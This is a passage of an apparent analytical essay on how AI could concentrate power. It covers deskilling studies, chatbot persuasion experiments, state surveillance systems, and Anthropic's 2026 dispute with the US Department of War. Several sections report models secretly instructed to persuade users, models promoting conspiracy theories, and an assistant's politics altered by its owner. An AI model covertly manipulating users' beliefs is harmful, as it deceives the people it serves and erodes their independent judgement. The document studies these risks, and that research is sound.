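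School studies show a similar difference between using AI to do the work and using it to understand the material. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

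A Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, which Education Week reported in November 2026, found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect among 1,686 papers. The reviewers concluded that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, though neither use helps consistently. One study used records from an online mathematics platform, where students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot, but not problems based on graphs. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and their results on text problems also fell behind in supervised tests.

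Most of the papers in the collection are preprints, and many of the causal studies took place in universities, not schools. Some gains lasted up to a week after students stopped using the AI, but nobody knows whether they last for years. Part of the difficulty, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), is that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage records cover millions of people but do not measure what they learned. It is therefore too early to conclude that AI is making whole populations less able.

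### Doctors who already had the skill

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether experts lose skills after working with AI. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but used it only on certain days. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI.

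A fall of six percentage points would be serious, but a loss of skill may not explain it. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, lower than the unaided rate before the AI was introduced. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not rule out other differences between the patients. They later described the work as "hypothesis-generating".

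A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% afterwards. After the team adjusted for the kinds of patient, the less experienced doctors' rates before and after using the AI were not significantly different.

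The two results are compatible, because doctors could have become worse at spotting tiny growths while still finding the larger ones. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers 17,604 examinations, links AI mainly to finding more very small growths, most of which the Norwegian measure leaves out. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may get less practice at what the AI does and give more attention to other parts of the job. They recommend regular sessions with the AI off. The evidence that experts lose skills is clearly weaker than the evidence that learners fail to acquire them.

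### Leaving personal decisions to an assistant

People also hand over choices that depend on their own values, such as whether to leave a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations with users from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, lead them to make moral judgements that were not really their own, or make them act against their values. For example, some users asked Claude for every line of their romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them, and apparently sent what it wrote.

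Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

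Most of these figures count risks, not harm, because the researchers could not see what users valued or did later. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had acted on a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had taken an action they regretted or that didn't reflect their values. Some users regretted messages they had sent and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never return to the chatbot to say so. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of people's ratings on a four-level scale, which is a fairly lenient test.

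In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risks received more approval than average. A company that trains its assistant to please users could therefore unintentionally make those users more deferential. The share of risky conversations in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were submitting ratings.

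### Writing and thinking alike

If millions of people take their wording and ideas from a few models, they may become more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI text suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. In a study described in *PAUSE* (2026), novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney often copied details from its pictures and produced less varied designs than those who used an image search or no aid.

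These experiments show that people who share a model produce more similar work while using it, but not that their opinions become more similar or that the effect lasts once they stop. Different users may also give the same model very different instructions, which could preserve some variety.

Thinking alike can make a group worse at deciding even if it makes each member better. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If everyone instead follows an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each person does better, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. Wiener thought that human variety protected people from the governing machine. Shared assistants could reduce that protection without anyone planning it, but an assistant's maker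 would gain control only if it could choose which way people's views moved.

### Losing a skill, depending on a supplier, and being controlled

Offloading can also make people far more capable. Without his notebook, Otto might not reach the museum at all. Clark and Chalmers thought that language lets people do thinking they could not do in their heads, and pen and paper do the same for long multiplication. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* notes that writing did not ruin memory and calculators did not destroy mathematics. This history is a good reason not to panic about losing skills, but it is less reassuring about power, because a calculator does a narrow job, anyone can check it against another brand, and its maker can't change its answers after selling it.

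People can become more capable with AI while becoming less capable without it. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) represents this with two quantities: k, what a person can do unaided, and b, the gap AI fills between k and what the person's work now demands. If a lawyer forgets how to draft contracts, her k falls. If another lawyer starts handling contracts in a language she can't read, her k stays the same but her b grows. Both now produce work they couldn't check on their own.

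Losing a skill leads to dependence only if the task still matters and there is no easy substitute. Sharma and colleagues, for example, do not count it as a loss of power when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. Dependence on one supplier also requires something such as a lack of rivals, or an assistant that holds years of notes the user cannot move elsewhere. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a proposed cycle in which delegating tasks weakens people's skills, which makes them delegate more. The idea comes from a survey of 299 students, which can suggest such a cycle but not prove that it happens.

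Dependence alone does not give a company control over its users. People depend on their electricity company, which could threaten to cut them off but cannot use the current to change their opinions. To steer its users, an assistant's maker would have to know which changes to its answers would produce the behaviour it wanted, and make them without users noticing or leaving. It would also need a motive, or a government able to force it. Users need not have lost any skill for this to work, because an expert who could check every answer is just as easy to mislead if she never does.

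Suppose, as an invented example, that the maker of a polyp detector quietly adjusts it to mark more harmless growths because hospitals pay for each removal. Doctors who have stopped looking for polyps themselves may remove whatever it marks. Those who still practise with the AI off are more likely to notice the change, and a hospital with a second supplier could compare the two systems. When doctors lose the skill, fewer people can catch such a change, although the loss does not in itself give the maker control.

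## Persuading people at scale

The maker of an assistant can steer its users only if the assistant's words change what they believe or do. Researchers have tested whether they do on about a hundred thousand people, mostly on political questions. They found large effects in paid experiments and a very small effect in everyday use.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion, in the strict sense, means changing people's beliefs or choices by giving them reasons they can weigh. Manipulation bypasses or misuses their judgement, for example by hiding who is speaking. Coercion changes their options by penalising the unwanted choice. Dubarle's state, which left grain merchants to choose between the planned price and bankruptcy, came close to coercion. Experimenters use "persuasion" more loosely, for any change of opinion that a message causes.

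A chatbot that gives true but selected facts can be engaged in either persuasion or manipulation. Suppose a town is about to vote on a new bypass. A chatbot tells a voter that the road would take lorries out of the centre and shorten ambulance journeys, but leaves out that it would cut through a wood and raise local taxes. If the Yes campaign runs the chatbot under its own name, this is ordinary persuasion, because the voter expects one side of the story and can ask the No campaign for the other. If a general assistant gives the same answer to a request for a fair summary, and its maker arranged the omission, this is manipulation, because the voter assumes that nothing else was worth mentioning. David Rand, a senior author on two of the largest experiments, says in Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

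If the assistant left out the wood only because its training data hardly mentioned it, most people would call this a mistake, though it could change just as many votes. It would become coercion only if, for example, the council gave parking permits to people who told the chatbot they supported the road.

A rough test for manipulation is whether a message would still influence people if they learned how it had been chosen. Many of the experimental results pass this test, because the participants knew they were talking to an AI and, in some studies, knew it would try to persuade them.

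### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's side on average, and 15.2 points if they initially disagreed. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

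The team then varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 points | Higher in larger models, if the later training was the same |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 points | 12.5 points lower |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 points | 2.2 points lower |
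| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 62% instead of 78% (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 points | – |

In the third row, the chatbot drafted at least twelve versions of each reply, and a model trained on earlier conversations chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so small political groups can use the technique as well as large companies and states.

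Persuasive models worked mostly by supplying a lot of information. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. With every method combined, the team estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. These conversations averaged 22 checkable claims, of which about 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% normally. The errors seem to have been a by-product, since a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. Requiring chatbots to be accurate would therefore leave much of their persuasive power intact.

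The result for tailoring is surprising because political consultants have long sold it as their main tool. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes, and some of the opponents were given the participant's age, sex, politics and other details. GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64% of the time, excluding ties, when it had those details, but did not significantly outperform people without them. The estimate is imprecise, with an 81% increase in the odds of greater agreement and a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. The benefit was also not statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were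 not clearly better than a generic one. Hackenburg's team tested three ways of tailoring on far more people and never gained more than a point, so the benefit is probably real but small.

### Voters, conspiracy theories and petitions

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move than opinions about policy. Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 election and assigned each to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Waldron, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of campaign advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump (a co-author quoted by Science in Poland gives 2.3). In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Chatbots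 were much less persuasive when the team prevented them from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Factual arguments can also change beliefs known for resisting evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it with evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20%. The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about errors in the dataset, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers published corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the result held.

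The same method can spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had debunked the theory. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened the case for the conspiracy, presumably because few true facts supported it. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

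Changing what people think may not change what they do. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective way to get them to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the petition. A ruler who wants a crowd at a rally may therefore get further by mobilising supporters than by converting opponents, although signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a rally.

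Much of the effect on opinions fades. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that 36% to 42% of it remained after a month in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, and about a third in Lin's American experiment. The fall in conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months, perhaps because those participants had heard specific answers to their own reasons for believing.

### From one conversation to an electorate

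These figures describe people who had the conversation. If 10% of the population has such a conversation and shifts by 4 points, the average shift across the whole population is 0.4 points. If two-thirds of that fades within a month, about 0.13 points remain.

A small shift in support also may not change a vote. Someone whose support for Trump falls from 90 to 86 will still vote for him, and a referee in the published reviews of the American study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, warned against inferring an election result from a shift of 2 or 3 points. The Canadian and Polish results are harder to dismiss, because roughly one in ten respondents there changed their stated vote, according to Rand in The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). If 10% of an electorate talked to chatbots supporting the same candidate, and one in ten of them switched to that candidate,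 1% of voters would change and the gap between two candidates would move by two points. The Polish presidential election of 2025 ended with a gap of 1.8 points. But this calculation assumes that the other side has no chatbots, that the conversations take place just before the vote, and that a tenth of the electorate would sit through them without pay.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion by an assistant that people were using for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and gave 3,160 registered American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others had the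 normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the campaign moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but changed their views no more than the rest. The same models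 changed opinions a great deal when the team tested them in single conversations, so a lack of ability does not explain the result.

Users also rated the altered assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that raised politics more often or argued harder would be easier to catch. This experiment is the best evidence against the fear that a company could quietly persuade a country. But it tested only a restrained set of instructions on one issue, and Velez and colleagues point out that a determined company could also train its model to be persuasive.

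### If most people ask the same assistant

Velez's 1-point estimate already includes people who never saw a mention. If 60% of voters used the same assistant and it had the same effect on each of them, the electorate would shift by about 0.6 points. That could decide a close election, but it falls far short of social control.

Many people would also use a dominant assistant to check what they heard elsewhere, which would give it another advantage that the experiment did not measure. Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister took bribes, and a reader asks the assistant whether the story is true. If it replies that the evidence is thin, the story loses some of its effect. The assistant would not have had to bring up politics, and its biased answer would not look out of place, because the reader asked the question.

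Such questions are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. They add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more engaged than average, and so harder to persuade. But such questions may become more common as people replace search engines with assistants, and the undecided voters who ask them are the people a campaign wants to reach.

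### Reasons for doubt

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than theories of propaganda assume. He says people compare a claim with what they already believe, consider what the speaker has to gain, and reject most messages that go against their interests. In his view, propaganda succeeds mainly when it tells people what they are already inclined to accept. Election research broadly supports this view. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

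The chatbot experiments support part of this argument, since participants responded to apparent evidence more than to psychological tricks. They also show that people will accept bad evidence if a chatbot presents enough of it. Mercier could answer that people risk little by being wrong about a conspiracy theory, because the belief rarely changes how they live. None of these experiments tried to persuade people to accept a serious loss, such as giving up their land or their pension. A government that wanted obedience would eventually have to ask for such a loss.

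Cambridge Analytica's work, the most famous case of political targeting, was also less sophisticated than its marketing suggested. The British firm obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz, mostly without their knowledge, and told clients it could match messages to each voter's personality. Donald Trump's campaign hired it in 2016. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, reported in October 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology. She found that it appeared to have exaggerated its claim to hold over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, and that some of its staff worried that its marketing overstated its work. Denham was investigating the use of personal data and did not measure whether the advertisements won votes, but later experiments found only a small benefit from tailoring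 messages, which makes a large effect unlikely.

Covert campaigns that use AI have had mixed results too. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

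Old techniques accounted for much of the Russian campaign's reach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material. Those reports are weak evidence of the campaign's success because their writers had good reason to exaggerate.

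### When a ruler removes the other side

The evidence for all these doubts comes from places where people could hear other views. Campaigns in a free election largely cancel each other out. If one party's chatbots move voters 4 points to the left and another's move them 4 points to the right, the net effect is zero. A ruler who bans the second party's chatbots gets the full 4-point shift, even if the first party's chatbots are no more persuasive than before. Experiments do not reproduce this, because participants return afterwards to the same newspapers, friends and rival parties. Costello and Pelrine's team found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory, but a censor could prevent such a correction.

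German radio provides some historical evidence. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) compared places with good and bad reception. Until 1933 the government kept the Nazis off the air, and they won fewer votes where reception was good. After Hitler became chancellor and took over the radio, it helped the Nazis gain votes within weeks. The broadcasts encouraged open antisemitism where it had deep historical roots but discouraged it where it had been weak, much as Mercier would expect.

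Censorship can work without blocking everything. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave Beijing university students free software for getting around China's internet controls. About half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. When the researchers also paid some students to look up answers in foreign newspapers for a few months, those students kept reading afterwards and became more critical of the government. Censorship therefore worked partly because people did not know what they were missing. A state-approved AI assistant that gave a quick, plausible answer to every question could leave them with even less reason to look elsewhere, even before the state punished anyone for doing so.

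### Who sets the political answers

Governments and owners already influence what chatbots say about politics. Since August 2023 China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, companies are to test their models on one bank of forbidden questions and another of acceptable ones. A model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the acceptable ones. The second limit prevents companies from complying by making their models refuse to discuss politics at all. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, users soon found that it would not discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. But DeepSeek had also published the model itself, and within weeks the American company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer such questions.

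In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order covers only the government's own purchases, but a company that wants federal contracts and would rather not maintain two versions of its model has a reason to adjust the one the public uses.

Elon Musk has intervened more directly in Grok, and evidently could change its politics, but not very precisely. In July 2025 Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates, a frequent concern of his. That month Grok also praised Hitler after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok that September and found that the changes had moved many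 of its answers about government and the economy to the right, but some of its answers on social questions to the left.

Outsiders can also try to steer an assistant by publishing material for it to find and repeat. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than the instructions they tested.

Independent testers can catch many such changes by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and comparing the answers. This works best where testers can publish what they find and users can act on it. Someone who dislikes Grok's politics can quickly switch to a rival. But China's rules apply to every chatbot offered to the public there, so a user who switches will get the same refusals unless they can reach a foreign service.

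## Watching and punishing a population

A government that fails to persuade people can still try to frighten them into obeying. It first has to find its opponents if it wants to punish them and leave most other people alone. Punishing people selectively takes five steps: officials collect data, link it to a named person, score the person, decide whom to deal with, and act.

Suppose residents plan a march against a waste incinerator. Phone masts log every phone near the planning meeting, and the phone company supplies the owners' names. A program scores each owner on the marches they have attended and the people they call. An officer selects everyone above a certain score, and police visit them the night before the march. A failure at any step can protect people, such as when a phone is registered in a false name or a constable never makes the visit.

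*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance and targeting systems, including Moscow's Sfera, which the city presented as a modern way to pay metro fares by face. By 2022 police had detained 141 residents for protesting after Sfera identified them. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before big public holidays, when no protest had yet taken place.

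Friend, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism*, say that such systems share four features: they take in huge amounts of data, draw conclusions nobody can inspect, decide automatically, and leave no human in the loop. Systems with no human in the loop are less common than this suggests, but human review may not help much. The Israeli military says analysts check each target that its Lavender system recommends in Gaza against international law. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, some analysts spent only 20 seconds on each target, checking that it was male.

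### What machine reading costs

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, did all this with people and paper. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16.4 million and, by the usual estimate, about 189,000 informers, though some historians think there were far fewer. By that estimate, there was one Stasi employee or informer for every 59 people. A country of ten million would need about 170,000 staff and informers to match that ratio.

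Suppose each of those ten million people writes or receives 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a day, or about 3,750 words of messages, posts and emails. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 15 minutes per citizen, so reading everything would take 312,500 people working eight-hour days. A language model would have to process 50 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million, Google's 2025 price for text fed into its small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that would cost $5,000 a day, or about 18 cents per citizen per year. Having the model write a 50-token note on each person would add $200 a day at its output price. At $3 per million tokens, a typical 2025 price for a much stronger model, the reading would cost about $55 million a year, which most governments could easily afford.

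In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls reporting on Edward Snowden's leaks from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which wanted to collect everything but could not analyse it all in time. When Congress asked what its mass collection had achieved, the NSA could point only to one $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Ball argues that language models have removed the limit on analysis, and that whether a country has pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets.

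Reading messages is only part of the work of watching a population. A government still has to get the text, which is easy if it controls the messaging companies but much harder if people use encrypted apps. Stasi informers could also report a conversation in a kitchen, start an argument to see who joined in, or spread a rumour to break up a group of friends. An AI agent can do some of this online, but not in a room without a phone. Machine reading replaces most of the clerks and some of the informers, but making arrests still takes about as much work as before.

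### The policing platform in Xinjiang

The harshest known system of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use mainly against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Sania and colleagues describe how it combines biometric and medical records, electricity use, locations, phone data and even a database of second-hand cars. Some of the cameras that feed it run software meant to recognise Uyghur faces. Officials can also record religious behaviour in it, such as donating to a mosque or preaching without permission. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's mobile app in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity or avoided using their front doors.

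The platform collects data by advanced methods, but the investigations that Sania and colleagues reviewed found that simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined whom to detain. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Outside estimates of the total number in the camps run to a million or more.

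So a government can do terrible harm without a model that can predict a person's next choice, let alone decode a thought. All of this required linked records, a large police force, and leaders who were willing to lock up innocent people.

### What social credit is

China's social credit system, which the government laid out in a 2014 plan, is mostly a collection of records and blacklists, and much of it concerns whether companies pay taxes and obey regulations. The best-known blacklist names people who have defied a court order, usually to pay a debt. There is no single national score for citizens, although many people outside China believe that an AI there gives everyone a score that rises with good deeds and falls with bad ones. Sania and colleagues come close to this belief when they mention the system in passing as mass surveillance that scores behaviour. Some towns have tried points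 schemes, including Rongcheng, where residents started with 1,000 points and could gain some by volunteering or lose some for traffic offences. Sesame Credit, which people often confuse with the government's system, is a private company's rating of its customers.

The blacklists still matter for social control, because they make punishment automatic. A person on the court's list cannot buy a plane ticket or a seat on a high-speed train. By the end of 2018 the system had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. Enforcement doesn't depend on a police officer at the airport, who might take pity on the traveller and let them through. The mechanism doesn't require AI, and a government could use it against anyone it added to the list.

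### Facial recognition and protest

Systems like these could be expensive and do nothing to prevent unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best test of this. It matched 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial recognition. When local unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

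It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. People are less likely to gather in a thunderstorm, and the police's past purchases cannot affect whether it rains. The team used weather data, together with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, to predict when a place was ripe for unrest. They then checked whether unrest rose less in places whose police already had more AI. With everything measured in standard deviations, and leaving out small terms, their result was roughly

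unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A,

where W is how favourable conditions are for unrest and A is how far the police's past purchases of AI are above average. Where A is 0, an increase of one in W adds 0.92 to unrest. Where A is 1, it adds only 0.69, or a quarter less. When police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which suggests that identifying people matters more than filming them.

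The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Police who bought more AI may also have become tougher in other ways. However, the result held when the team accounted for police hiring, and AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no such effect. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, but the team found similar results for each type of event. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, but their results are good evidence that facial recognition helps to prevent unrest. The results date from before police could use modern language models.

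Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards a state that needs fewer people to carry out its orders. Within two years of their first police contract in a restive area, companies had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and were about three times as likely to start exporting.

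But PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points out that protests over wages, land and pollution continue in China, and that the Communist Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations to control people.

### Buying data in a democracy

Democracies have many of the same tools, and sometimes use them with surprisingly few checks. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar data from brokers, who collect it from apps. Ball explains that such purchases can also identify an anonymous critic. For example, if someone has used a social media account to log in to a delivery service, a broker may be able to connect the account to a name and address.

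Private companies also run surveillance networks. Sania and colleagues report that Flock Safety's number-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, for customers including police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. Police have to log a reason for each search, but investigators found that many entries were too vague to audit. Informal sharing has also let federal agencies get round state laws on the data. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler calls the use of contractors "a way to sidestep warrant requirements".

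Ball imagines federal agents combining all this before a protest. They would buy data to identify the organisers, send AI-run personas into their group chats, and load their faces into recognition systems. The scenario is hypothetical but needs no new technology. The main difference from Moscow is that Americans can sue, publish and vote, and public pressure sometimes works. Amsterdam, for example, tested a program for detecting welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and dropped it after a series of audits. People across the political spectrum oppose Flock's cameras, according to The Intercept's Sam Biddle. But a fragmented network is harder to abolish than a single city program because nobody is in charge of all of it.

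### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic's attempt to keep its AI model Claude out of mass surveillance led to a long fight with the US government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a contract that banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not those two.

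Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, if an agency can legally buy commercial location records on millions of people, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not stop it from having Claude search them all.

The department argued that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He later accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Dario Amodei,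 who runs Anthropic, agreed that the department makes military decisions, but said that the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. These measures went beyond choosing another supplier, which would have been an ordinary business decision. Three days earlier Hegseth had threatened either to take this step or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as so essential that Anthropic had to supply it without restrictions.

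In a memo giving the official reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the military would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael later added that Anthropic had wanted the department to call in real time for exceptions to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot change or shut down Claude once the military has installed it. It also cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

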